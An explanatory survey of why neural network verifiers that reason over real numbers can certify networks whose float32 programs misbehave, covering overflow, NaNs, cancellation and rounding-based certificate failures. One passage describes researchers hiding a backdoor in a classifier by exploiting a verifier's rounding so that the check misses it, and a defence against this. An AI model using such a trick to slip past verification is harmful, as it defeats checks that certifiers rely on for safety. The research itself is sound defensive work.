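# Verifying neural network code in floating-point arithmetic, and what real-number verifiers miss

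## What is being verified, and what floating-point arithmetic is

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof, usually automated, to establish that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some range, not only on the inputs that were tested. Demand for it comes mostly from applications where a wrong output is expensive or dangerous, such as aircraft, robots and power systems. When a verification tool reports that a network is safe, what that means depends on exactly what the tool has proved.

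A verifier could check a neural network in at least three forms. The first is a mathematical function on real numbers. The second is a program, often in C, that computes approximately that function using numbers of limited precision. The third is the machine code that a compiler produces from that program for a particular processor. Most verifiers prove properties of the function, but an aircraft that uses the network runs the machine code.

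### Networks, properties and verdicts

As a function, a network f takes a vector of n_0 real numbers and returns a vector of n_L real numbers. It does so by applying L simpler functions, the layers, one after another:

f = ℓ_L ∘ … ∘ ℓ_2 ∘ ℓ_1

Some layers are affine, meaning they compute Ax + b, where training has fixed the matrix A (the weights) and the vector b (the biases). Others apply an activation function to each number separately. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

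A safety property of f has the form

x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out

The precondition, on the left, specifies which inputs the property covers, and the postcondition, on the right, specifies what must then hold of the outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network receives five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder (distance, angles and speeds) and picks one of five advisories. One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Here D_in is a box that limits each measurement to an interval, and D_out is a constraint on the scores of the five advisories.

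The property that researchers study most is adversarial robustness. Let c be an input, say a photograph, to which the network assigns some class by giving that class the highest score. The network is robust around c if no small change to the photograph changes the class:

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε ⟹ arg max f(x) = arg max f(c)

In image benchmarks ε may be as small as 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale, and every pixel can change by up to ε at once. To check robustness, a verifier can append a final affine layer that subtracts each rival class's score from the correct class's score, then show that none of the differences can be negative.

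The verdict "safe" means that the property holds on all inputs the precondition covers, and "unsafe" means that some input, called a counterexample, violates it. A verifier may also give up and answer "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) states the two standards by which the field judges a verifier. It is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Neither standard implies the other. For example, a tool that tries a few thousand inputs and answers "safe" whenever none of them violates the property is complete, because it answers "safe" for every network that is safe. But it is not sound, because it can miss a counterexample, so its "safe" verdicts are not proofs.

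A verifier's soundness is relative to the object it analyzes. A verifier that is sound for f, the network's function over the real numbers, may still declare a network safe when the program that runs it is unsafe.

### The function, the C program and the machine code

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write f for the function over the reals and f̂ for its digital counterpart, whose inputs and outputs are floating-point numbers. Szász and colleagues make the same distinction between the theoretical and the deployed network, and Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between what the verifier analyses and what runs an "implementation gap". Whoever turns f into a program must choose the number format, the order in which to add up a long sum, the formula for each activation function, and the library that supplies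 the exponential, none of which f specifies. ONNX, the usual exchange format for networks, does not specify them either. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that it leaves out the order of operations, without which nobody can determine what a floating-point network will return.

*NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of what can follow. The researchers took one problem from the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The network had five inputs, five outputs and three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Five verifiers had declared the property violated, each with a counterexample. The researchers translated the network into C, compiled it and tried the counterexamples, and none violated the property. Such a counterexample is spurious. It may well be a genuine counterexample to f, since the experiment does not rule that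 out, but the program satisfies the property on that input.

The C source code does not fully determine a program's floating-point results. In *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*, Monniaux (2008) argues that a C program free of undefined behaviour can give different results when different standard-compliant compilers translate it for the same standard-compliant platform. His best-known example is the older floating-point unit of Intel processors, which calculates in 80-bit registers. A result can depend on whether the compiler kept an intermediate value in a register or stored it in memory, where it loses the extra bits. Even adding a logging statement that computes nothing can change the result. Later Intel processors have a unit that follows the standard fully, and compilers now prefer it.

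Compiler options are a more durable problem. Kahan's compensated summation is an algorithm that estimates the rounding error of each addition and corrects for it in the next. In real arithmetic that error is always zero, so a compiler allowed to treat floating-point sums as real ones can remove the correction. *Verificarlo* (2015) documents a case in which the compiler, run with -O3 and -ffast-math, turned the algorithm into the naive sum it was meant to replace. The correction was still in the source code, so a source-level analysis would not have detected its removal. According to the *Report of the HPC Correctness Summit, Jan 25–26, 2017, Washington, DC* (2017), all compilers offer such options, and the speedup can be manyfold, which makes them tempting. A proof about the C program applies to the machine code only if the compiler has preserved the arithmetic that the proof assumed.

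### The float32 format

That arithmetic is, in most cases, the 32-bit format of the IEEE 754 standard, float32 for short, which is the default in the machine learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow and normally the meaning of `float` in C. It spends one bit on the sign s, eight on an exponent field E and 23 on a fraction m. For E between 1 and 254 the number is

(−1)^s × 1.m × 2^(E − 127)

with 1.m in binary. The leading 1 is always there and so needs no bit of its own, which gives 24 significant bits for the price of 23. The number 12.375, for instance, is 1100.011 in binary, or 1.100011 × 2^3. Its sign bit is 0, its exponent field is 130 and its fraction is 100011 followed by seventeen zeros. That one fits exactly. The number 0.1 does not fit, because its binary expansion never ends, and a programmer who writes 0.1 gets roughly 0.1000000015.

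The gap between neighbouring float32 numbers is called the "unit in the last place", or ulp. Between 1 and 2 it is 2^−23, about 0.00000012. It doubles at each power of two, so it is 1 between 2^23 and 2^24, and just above 2^24 it is 2.

When the exact result of an operation falls between two representable numbers, the processor has to round. IEEE 754 has several rounding modes, but nearly all programs use the default, which takes the nearest representable number and, if two are equally near, the one whose last bit is zero (ties go to even). For addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root, the standard requires the result to be the exact value rounded once. Each of these operations is therefore precisely defined, which makes C-level verification possible. Difficulties arise from long chains of operations and from functions such as the exponential and the sine. Monniaux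 notes that the standard he describes does not specify the results of such functions.

In float32, adding 1 to 2^24, or 16,777,216, leaves it unchanged. The exact sum, 16,777,217, lies halfway between the neighbouring float32 numbers 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and is rounded to the first because its last bit is even. A loop that adds 1 a million times therefore also leaves 16,777,216 unchanged. Adding 1 to 16,777,218, however, gives 16,777,220, because the neighbour with the even last bit is now the larger one. Szász and colleagues use 2^24 to show how much a result can depend on the format, since 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, computed from left to right, is 0 in float32 and 1 in the 64-bit format. The function f involves no rounding, so a proof about f can use the fact that y + 1 is greater than y.

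The two remaining values of the exponent field, 0 and 255, have special meanings. When E = 0, the leading bit is 0 instead of 1 and the exponent stays at −126. This gives positive and negative zero and the subnormal numbers, which fill the space between zero and the smallest ordinary number, about 1.2 × 10^−38. The subnormals go down to 2^−149 and have fewer significant bits as they get smaller. For ordinary numbers, rounding to nearest introduces an error of at most half an ulp, which is a relative error of at most 2^−24. That relative bound fails for subnormals, so, as Monniaux warns, an error bound with only a relative term is wrong near zero.

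With E = 255 and a zero fraction, the value is plus or minus infinity. Infinity results from overflow, when a result is too large for the format, or from dividing a nonzero number by zero. The largest finite number is about 3.4 × 10^38. With E = 255 and any other fraction, the value is NaN, "not a number", which results from operations such as 0/0, infinity minus infinity or the square root of −1. Every ordered comparison with NaN is false. If an output y is NaN, then y ≥ 0 and y < 0 are both false, a case that real-valued reasoning excludes because one of them holds for every real number.

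Machine-learning hardware often uses shorter, much coarser formats than float32, including float16, Google's bfloat16 and the 8-bit FP8 formats that Nvidia, ARM and Intel support. The last column gives the smallest positive whole number n for which n + 1 rounds to n.

| Format | Exponent bits | Significant bits | Largest finite value | n + 1 = n from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 24 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 16,777,216 |
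| float16 | 5 | 11 | 65,504 | 2,048 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 8 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 256 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 4 | 448 | 16 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 3 | 57,344 | 8 |

### What real-valued verifiers do, and how far they reach

A real-valued verifier, one that treats the network as a function over the reals, commonly encloses each layer between linear bounds. Affine layers are already linear. For a ReLU whose input z can range from −1 to 3, the output is never above the line 0.75(z + 1) and never below zero. Chaining such bounds through the layers yields a linear lower bound on the output, whose minimum over the input box is easy to compute. If that minimum satisfies the postcondition, the proof is done. If not, the bounds may be too loose, so the verifier splits the input box, or treats the cases z ≥ 0 and z < 0 separately, and bounds each part again, more tightly. This method is called branch and bound. Other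 verifiers pass the whole problem to a general solver, either for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which decides whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution, or for mixed-integer programming, where each ReLU becomes a yes-or-no variable. For the most common networks and properties the problem is NP-complete, so any method will run into hard cases.

These methods can still handle large networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools again combined branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved all 18 problems on VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. On a residual network with 3.6 million parameters, it solved 88.5% of 200 problems, slightly less than the runner-up, Vibecheck. But it solved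 only 61.5% of 200 problems on two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Parameter count is evidently a poor measure of difficulty. The kind of nonlinearity matters, and so does the size of the input region; some of the VGGNet16 problems let only one pixel vary. Another tool, ACT, classified all 200 transformer problems as safe. That result is hard to assess because the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find an adversarial example, so few of the remaining problems could expose an unsound verifier.

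These verdicts are about f. The organisers test each submitted counterexample by running the network, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this reference run is a finite-precision computation and may not agree with real arithmetic.

A software verifier, by contrast, decides whether any input can make a program violate a stated property, and it has to account for the arithmetic the program actually uses. This takes much more work, and the networks it can handle are much smaller. The largest network in the 2025 benchmark by Manino and colleagues has about 170,000 parameters, roughly 1/800 as many as VGGNet16.

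Small networks on microcontrollers are the natural place to start, and their size is only one reason. A network in PyTorch or TensorFlow relies on layers of library code that behave differently across computing platforms, so there is no single program to verify. For microcontrollers, tools such as onnx2c and keras2c turn a trained network into plain, self-contained C that specifies the order of every addition. Engineers of critical embedded systems also tend to favour C, and their field has learned how much damage numerical errors can do. Manino and colleagues recall that a 370-million-dollar rocket was lost in flight after an error in converting one number type to another, though no neural network was involved.

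## Faults that appear when a component is run in floating point

Most components of a neural network are short formulas, and several of them lose some of their mathematical properties when a program evaluates them in float32. The resulting errors range from the smallest possible in float32 to ones that leave no usable output.

### SoftSign: an increasing function that decreases

SoftSign is an activation function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. Programmers use it as a cheap replacement for functions that need an exponential. Its formula is

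softsign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

A larger x always gives a larger result over the reals, but not always in float32. Manino and colleagues show this with the inputs x₁ = 15 and x₂ = 15.00000286102294921875. Float32 numbers between 8 and 16 are 2^−20 apart, so x₂, which equals 15 + 3 × 2^−20, is the third float32 number after 15.

For x₁ the arithmetic is exact. The sum is 16, and 15/16 is 0.9375, which float32 can represent.

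For x₂ the exact sum is 16 + 3 × 2^−20. Above 16, however, neighbouring numbers are 2^−19 apart, and this sum lies exactly halfway between 16 + 2^−19 and 16 + 2^−18. The second of these has the even last bit, so the processor rounds up to it. What it then divides is

(15 + 3 × 2^−20) / (16 + 4 × 2^−20)

Rounding makes the numerator grow by three units and the denominator by four. Because 3/4 is less than the fraction's original value of 15/16, the fraction falls. Without rounding, the numerator and denominator would grow by the same amount, which always raises a positive fraction below 1. The exact quotient after rounding both terms is about 0.9375 − 0.75 × 2^−24, which rounds to 0.9375 − 2^−24 in float32, or roughly 0.93749994, so the larger input produces the smaller output.

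The neighbouring inputs show the same effect in both directions. In this table u stands for 2^−20.

| x | 1 + x, exact | 1 + x, rounded | softsign(x) in float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + u | 16 + u | 16 | 0.9375 + 2^−24 |
| 15 + 2u | 16 + 2u | 16 + 2u | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 3u | 16 + 3u | 16 + 4u | 0.9375 − 2^−24 |
| 15 + 4u | 16 + 4u | 16 + 4u | 0.9375 |

The true function rises by about 2^−28 at each step, a sixteenth of an ulp, so the best float32 answer in all five rows is 0.9375. A correctly rounded SoftSign, which returns the float32 number nearest to the exact result, could never decrease as its input increases, because rounding does not reverse the order of two numbers. The C code rounds twice, first the sum and then the quotient, and its output does decrease, even though each operation follows IEEE 754 exactly.

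### Overflow in softmax and tanh

e^x exceeds the largest float32 number once x passes about 88.72. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) lists the corresponding limits on x for other formats, which are about 710 for the 64-bit format and 11.0 for float16.

Classifiers run into this limit through softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities:

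softmax(x)_i = e^(x_i) / (e^(x_1) + … + e^(x_n))

Suppose a program follows this formula literally and the scores are (100, 0). The first exponential, e^100, is about 2.7 × 10^43, so it overflows to infinity, and so does the sum. The first probability is then infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN, and the second is 1 divided by infinity, which is 0. The correct first probability is almost exactly 1.

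Very negative scores can also produce NaN. In an example from *DeepStability* (Kloberdanz, Kloberdanz and Le, 2022), every score is −1,000 or lower, so every exponential underflows to zero and each probability becomes 0/0. The program can also return wrong probabilities without producing a NaN. For the scores (88.5, 88.5), both exponentials are finite, about 2.7 × 10^38, but their sum overflows to infinity. A finite number divided by infinity is zero, so the program returns (0, 0) instead of (0.5, 0.5).

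The usual fix is to subtract the largest score from every score before exponentiating. In real arithmetic this doesn't change the result, since it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, e^(−max). In floating point it prevents both failures. No exponent is now positive, so every exponential is at most 1. The largest score contributes exactly e^0 = 1, so the denominator is between 1 and n. Other terms may still underflow to zero, but they are negligible next to 1. For (100, 0), the fixed program computes e^0 and e^−100 and returns 1 and a subnormal number near 4 × 10^−44.

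Blanchard and colleagues asked whether this costs any accuracy, and found that the error bounds with and without the subtraction are broadly similar. They were less satisfied with another rewriting, which avoids the division:

softmax(x)_j = exp(x_j − log(e^(x_1) + … + e^(x_n)))

Softmax can be computed as exp(xᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)), but the logarithm can be large and so have a large rounding error, which the outer exponential turns into a relative error in the result. For the scores (1000, 1000), the logarithm should be 1000.693147, but float32 numbers near 1000 are about 0.00006 apart. Even with the inner sum guarded against overflow, the formula returns 0.499985 for each class instead of 0.5. On the same scores, dividing the exponentials directly gives NaN, while subtracting the largest score from each score first gives the correct 0.5.

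The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, another common activation function, has a similar weakness. One textbook formula is

tanh(x) = (e^(2x) − 1) / (e^(2x) + 1)

At x = 45, the program computes e^90, which overflows to infinity. It then divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN, although the true value is within 10^−38 of 1. At x = −45 it correctly returns −1, so testing only negative inputs would miss the fault.

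Programmers have repeatedly found tanh implementations that return NaN where the result should be 1 or −1. ONNX Runtime's *Fix Tanh explosion*, a patch to a widely used program for running networks, replaced a formula that gave NaN for tanh(1000) on some platforms with one that uses only exponentials of negative numbers. In *Vulkan*, a patch to the language-model program llama.cpp, stduhpf (2024) reported that tanh returned NaN on an AMD graphics card where the CPU returned 1 or −1. An automated comparison of the two revealed the discrepancy, though stduhpf had noticed no ill effects in use. In January 2026, the compiler project LLVM (2026) received a report of a tanh that gives NaN when compiled by one route and 1.0 when compiled by another.

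An earlier fix in llama.cpp replaced tanh(x) with 1 − 2/(e^(2x) + 1). If the exponential overflows, the fraction becomes zero and the result is 1, which is correct.

Subtracting the maximum works only if the maximum is finite. If every score is minus infinity, subtracting the maximum means subtracting minus infinity from itself, which again produces a NaN. This can happen in language models, where programs commonly exclude a word by setting its score to minus infinity. Another llama.cpp patch, *vulkan* (Bolz, 2025), changed the starting value of a running maximum from minus infinity to half the most negative finite number to make a NaN less likely.

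A real-valued verifier does not represent these faults. In its model, e^100 is an ordinary number, the denominator of softmax is always positive, and neither infinity nor NaN exists. The guarded and unguarded softmax are the same function over the reals, so a verifier that receives only this function cannot determine which program the engineer wrote. Its proof that every probability lies between 0 and 1 is correct for that function, but the unguarded program still returns NaN.

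### How a NaN spreads, and how it disappears

If one input to a fully connected affine layer is NaN, every output is NaN, because any sum that includes a NaN is NaN. This is true even where the input's weight is zero, since zero times NaN is also NaN.

A floating-point fault during training can permanently damage a network. Kloberdanz and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an unguarded softmax at the end. They describe a failure in which the probability of one wrong class underflowed to zero. The training step divides each class's label, which is 0 for a wrong class, by its probability, so it computed 0/0, which gave NaN. The NaN spread through the gradient to the weights, and after a couple of passes through the data, the weights, biases and loss were all NaN. They add that the libraries Keras and PyTorch continue training anyway.

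Subtracting the maximum does not fully fix this case. On the scores (10, 100, 1000), the repaired softmax in the same study returns (0, 0, 1), and the same division would fail on those zeros. A safer program skips the probability and directly calculates the logarithm used in the loss, as the score minus the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, with the maximum subtracted inside that sum.

In a trained network with finite weights, what happens to a NaN depends on details as small as how the programmer wrote ReLU. These three C expressions are equivalent over the reals:

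| C expression for ReLU | Result if x is NaN | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `fmaxf(x, 0.0f)` | 0 | `fmaxf` ignores a NaN if its other argument is a number |
| `x > 0 ? x : 0` | 0 | the comparison is false, which selects 0 |
| `x < 0 ? 0 : x` | NaN | the comparison is false, which selects x |

Manino and colleagues use the first form in their example. If every value in a layer is NaN, that form turns them all into zeros, and the next affine layer, Ax + b, returns only its biases b. The network's final output then looks ordinary but has nothing to do with its input.

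A NaN can also go unnoticed in the final decision. Suppose the scores are (0, 100), so the second class should win. The unguarded softmax returns (0, NaN). A typical loop for finding the largest entry starts with the first and changes its choice only when a later entry is greater. Since NaN > 0 is false, the loop returns the first class. An assertion that tests for a violation with an ordinary comparison can pass despite a NaN for the same reason.

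Libraries can also return different results for the same input. In *Relax ONNX ArgMax returns different index from ONNX Runtime*, ALinrunrun gave the list (2, NaN, 7, 4, 1) to two programs that should return the position of the largest entry. ONNX Runtime returned the position of the NaN, as the numerical library NumPy does. TVM, a compiler for neural networks, returned the position of the 7.

Developers disagree about whether ReLU should preserve NaN. ONNX's *Relu* defines the function as max(0, x), which doesn't settle the question because max can be defined to handle NaN in different ways. On Intel processors the ordinary maximum instruction returns its second operand if either one is NaN, so the result depends on the order of the arguments. In June 2026 TVM accepted a patch by cchung100m (2026), *Preserve NaN in Relu to align with ONNX Runtime*. A maintainer then objected that the explicit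 check would slow down every computation for a corner case that perhaps only automated testing tools produce, and preferred to leave the behaviour undefined. In *ReLU Clips NaNs to Zero*, a user of the MXNet library made the opposite complaint, after finding that ReLU had hidden a bug they were looking for. The maintainer's priorities are reasonable for a recommendation system, but the user has the better case in an aircraft, because a NaN that reaches the output can trigger a fallback, while a zero can't be distinguished from a valid one.

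### Cancellation and conversion to integers

Unlike overflow, which requires large exponents, cancellation can ruin a result computed from numbers of moderate size. It occurs when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers that already contain rounding errors. The leading digits cancel, and the errors make up much or all of what remains.

Layer normalisation, a common component that rescales a list of numbers to a standard spread, can return NaN in floating point if it computes the variance with a well-known shortcut, the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Take six inputs, all equal to 5,010, whose variance is zero. Each square is 25,100,100, which float32 represents exactly. Adding the six squares one after another gives 150,600,592 after rounding, 8 less than the true sum. Dividing by six then gives 25,100,098 in float32. The square of the mean is 25,100,100, so the computed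 variance is −2. Layer normalisation next adds a tiny constant, typically 0.00001, and takes the square root, which is NaN because the number is still negative.

Cancellation of this kind would explain the NaNs addressed by *Fix CPU LayerNormalization NaNs on large constant inputs*, a patch proposed for ONNX Runtime in 2026 that clamps the variance. Variance is never negative over the reals, so a real-valued proof may assume that its square root is defined. Subtracting the mean from each input before squaring requires a second pass through the data, but gives a variance of exactly zero in this example.

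Adding a small number to 1 causes a related loss. Blanchard and colleagues point out that if z is small enough, 1 + z rounds to 1, so log(1 + z) comes out as 0 instead of a value close to z. The activation function SoftPlus, log(1 + e^x), therefore returns 0 at x = −20 instead of about 2 × 10^−9. At x = 100, e^x overflows and SoftPlus returns infinity instead of 100. C's `log1p` function computes log(1 + z) accurately for small z but does not prevent the overflow.

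Programs also convert floating-point numbers to integers, for instance to store activations in eight bits or to calculate an array index. If the value does not fit the integer type, the C standard leaves the behaviour undefined. Converting 3 billion to a 32-bit signed integer typically gives −2,147,483,648 on an Intel processor and 2,147,483,647 on an ARM one. This fault destroyed the Ariane 5 rocket that Manino and colleagues recall. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket's guidance software had tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer that could not hold it.

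Even a floating-point value well within range can convert to the wrong integer, because C discards the fractional part. ONNX Runtime's *Optimize resize webgpu op & fix precision issues* describes off-by-one errors in a speech model, caused by dividing 21,600 by 72. Correctly rounded division gives exactly 300, but the graphics code seemingly produced a slightly smaller quotient, which becomes 299 when truncated.

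Small conversion errors can also accumulate. A Patriot battery that had been running continuously for more than 100 hours failed to stop a missile that killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to a time conversion error in 24-bit registers, whose effect had grown as the battery ran.

### How common these faults are

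Kloberdanz and colleagues searched the change histories of PyTorch and TensorFlow and found 252 changes related to numerical stability, 187 of them repairs. Overflow accounted for 47% of the errors, loss of precision for 34% and underflow for 16%. These shares partly reflect the search, because the six terms used for TensorFlow included "overflow" and "underflow" but not "precision". Still, the study shows that such faults are routine in mature libraries that many experts maintain.

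For NeuroCodeBench 2.0, their 2025 benchmark, Manino and colleagues wrote down textbook properties of the functions that networks use, such as that the exponential never decreases, that e^x is at least x + 1, or that cosine is symmetric around zero. They then tested each property on every possible float32 input. Of 58 properties of functions in the C maths library, 16 fail, as do 13 of 57 properties of activation functions, or about a quarter overall. This fraction does not estimate how often networks misbehave, because the researchers chose the properties to test verifiers and wanted a mixture of true and false ones.

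The counts also don't measure severity, because a single violating input makes a property unsafe no matter how small the violation. One of the examples, the identity log(e^x) = x, can fail by a small or a large amount if a program tests it as an exact equality. At x = 10^−8, e^x rounds to 1 and the logarithm returns 0, an error of 10^−8, while at x = 100 the result is infinity.

An engineer who can tolerate SoftSign's error can weaken the property to let the output fall by up to 2^−22 as the input grows. The program satisfies this weaker property because each of its two roundings introduces a relative error of at most 2^−24, which keeps every computed value within 2^−23 of the true one. Weakening the property does not help with an unguarded softmax, because the result can be NaN, which is not close to any number. For softmax, the engineer must either rewrite the formula or prove that the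 computed scores stay in a range where neither the exponentials nor their sum can overflow and at least one exponential stays above zero.

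## Why a proof over real numbers can fail for the network that runs

A program can violate a property that f satisfies even without overflow or NaNs. Ordinary rounding errors can cause the violation if they are larger than the margin the proof guarantees.

### Two places where rounding enters

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, distinguishes two computations where rounding can make a verifier's verdict false. The network rounds when it runs, and the verifier usually rounds too, because it calculates its bounds or solves its optimisation problem with floating-point numbers.

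For a classifier, let m(x) be the score of the correct class minus the highest rival score. The network is robust on a region D if m is positive everywhere in D. The running program computes m(x) + e(x), where e(x) is the rounding error for that input. Let E be the largest size that e(x) reaches in D. The verifier, for its part, computes a number b as a lower bound on m, and its own rounding may have made b too large by up to v. The program keeps the correct class throughout D if

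b − v > E

because b − v is a true lower bound on m. A real-valued verifier that ignores rounding checks only that b > 0.

Using exact arithmetic in the verifier, for instance with fractions of arbitrarily large whole numbers, makes v zero but does not change E, because the network still runs in float32. Suppose a program computes (2^24 + x) − 2^24 for inputs x between 0.5 and 1. Over the reals the result is x, so an exact verifier correctly proves that it is at least 0.5. In float32, 2^24 + x rounds to 2^24 for every such x, so the program returns 0, which is below the proven bound.

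Most verifiers account for neither kind of rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among those that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. These are five of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026. PyRAT, which came third, uses interval arithmetic that rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so its own rounding can loosen a bound but can't make it false.

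### Misclassified images inside certified regions

Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that uses a mixed-integer solver. MIPVerify is complete over the reals, so in principle it accepts every robust image, including those where the smallest value of m in the region is barely above zero. Jia and Rinard prove that if a continuous network is robust somewhere and does not give every input the same class, there are inputs whose worst-case margin is positive but arbitrarily small.

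To find a counterexample, Jia and Rinard took a test image that the verifier accepted and darkened it until the verifier was close to rejecting it, aiming to stop short of the rejection point by no more than a ten-millionth of the original brightness. They then found the image with the lowest margin in the surrounding region and made random changes of about 10^−7 to its pixels. Changes this small hardly affect f, but they alter how the intermediate results round, and the computed scores jump irregularly, sometimes enough to change the class. Jia and Rinard could attribute the jumps to rounding because, in the case they examined, no ReLU switched between its two branches.

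They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five convolution implementations available in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image inside the certified region.

| Implementation of convolution | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
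| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The verifier gave a single verdict for all five implementations. The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and half of its 64 cases failed.

The 82 cases don't give an error rate for ordinary use, because the researchers had tuned each image to sit at the boundary. The other 238 cases don't show that the network was safe there, either. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the starting margin was below 8.3 × 10^−7, and in 18 of those the program already misclassified the starting image. The starting margin was larger in the cases where the search failed, either because the slow verifier had timed out before getting close enough to the boundary or because the verifier's arithmetic differed too much from the implementation's.

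CROWN, an incomplete verifier and forerunner of α,β-CROWN, did better on the same images. It computes linear bounds without splitting the problem into cases, and it certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the borderline ones. Because its bounds are loose, it certifies an image only if there is some margin, and here that margin happened to be large enough to cover the rounding error.

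Jia and Rinard then built a network that CROWN certified around a chosen input, yet on each of the five implementations they found an input in the certified region that changed the class. The failure came from a common shortcut. When a ReLU is active on the whole region, it leaves its input unchanged, so a verifier can merge the layers before and after it into one. The merged layer is equivalent to the originals over the reals, but a program that runs them separately rounds at different points. If the network's decisive score is exactly at its threshold, that difference can determine the class.

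### Errors in the verifier's own arithmetic

MIPVerify's solver works in 64-bit floating point, so these experiments do not show how much of the failure came from the verifier and how much from the network. A linear classifier makes the verifier's part easier to see. If it decides by the sign of w·x + c, the distance from x to the decision boundary is

R = |w·x + c| / ‖w‖

and no smaller change to x can alter the class. A program that evaluates this formula can round the result up, which leaves a thin shell of inputs beyond the true radius but inside the reported one.

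In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for misclassified inputs inside the reported radius, without modifying the models or the original inputs. They succeeded in over 50% of attempts on random linear classifiers, up to 23% on a linear classifier for MNIST, and up to 15% on a neural network that a bound-propagation verifier had certified. They used floating-point arithmetic to measure the size of each change to an input, so some of the misclassified inputs may have been outside the reported radius. When they used a guaranteed upper bound on the size instead, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

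These rates are high partly because Jin and colleagues attacked inputs at the largest radius the tool could certify, where every input is a borderline case. If a user fixes ε in advance and asks for a yes or no, most inputs will have a wider margin.

Rounding in the verifier can also hide a large fault. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed a small network with an obvious counterexample and ran MIPVerify on 8,500 variants of it with each of three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. In every run, MIPVerify wrongly reported that no counterexample existed. The network's answer depended on a small term that survived when the network did its additions but was lost to rounding when the solver did them in a different order. The network and the verifier both used the 64-bit format, so a difference in precision was not the cause. Users can do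 little about this, because commercial solvers rearrange problems according to proprietary rules.

The researchers used the same weakness to hide a backdoor in an MNIST classifier, which gave a wrong class when the image contained a certain pattern. MIPVerify reported that an allowed change could cause an error on 4.38% of test images, the same as for the original classifier, but the true figure was 100%. These failures did not depend on a narrow margin in the network as it ran, unlike those on the images that Jia and Rinard tuned to the boundary.

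Short trials suggest that other verifiers share MIPVerify's weakness. Neurify declared the backdoored network safe on all 1,000 test images it processed, and nnenum did so on 180 of 980. RefinePoly was wrong on 33 of 980, although it builds on DeepPoly, whose designers say it accounts for floating-point error. The guarantee was probably lost in the mixed-integer solver that RefinePoly adds. Zombori and colleagues call these results preliminary, and Neurify's may be partly due to an ordinary bug, since its bounds included infinities and NaNs.

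Zombori and colleagues also propose a defence, which is to change every weight at random by up to a billionth of its size and verify the resulting network. This barely affects an ordinary network, and the original classifier's accuracy and reported robustness did not change. But the backdoor relied on large numbers cancelling exactly, and in about half of the perturbed networks it stopped working permanently. They tested one network in which it survived, and MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of test images. A certification body could therefore approve the perturbed network in place of the one submitted. The defence targets this attack, and they expect that other attacks are possible.

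### A certifier that computes exactly

Murray's experiments test a certifier from earlier work by Tobler, Syeda and Murray. It calculates with exact fractions, so it introduces no rounding of its own, and a machine-checked proof establishes that its certificates are correct over the reals. Any false certificate must therefore come from the way the network runs.

The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the margin m can change per unit of distance between inputs. It certifies x at radius ε if

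m(x) > L · ε

since m can't fall to zero within that distance. The distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. One constant has to serve for all inputs, so L usually overstates the change near any particular x, and the certifier rejects many inputs that are in fact robust. Murray asked whether this caution was enough to absorb the network's rounding. For a certificate to fail, the rounding errors in the margins of x and of some nearby x′ must together exceed two amounts of spare room: the amount by which x passed the test, and the amount by which L · ε overstates the real fall in the margin between x and x′.

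Murray first searched for any failure at all, on three float32 networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The search moved from a test image across the decision boundary, then narrowed in on the crossing from both sides. Murray stopped after finding 30 counterexamples per network, and an independent check in exact arithmetic confirmed them all. So a conservative certifier can still issue certificates that are unsound for the running program. But the radii were only about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6. Two different images with ordinary 8-bit pixels are at least 1/255 (about 0.004) apart, roughly 2,000 times the largest of these radii.

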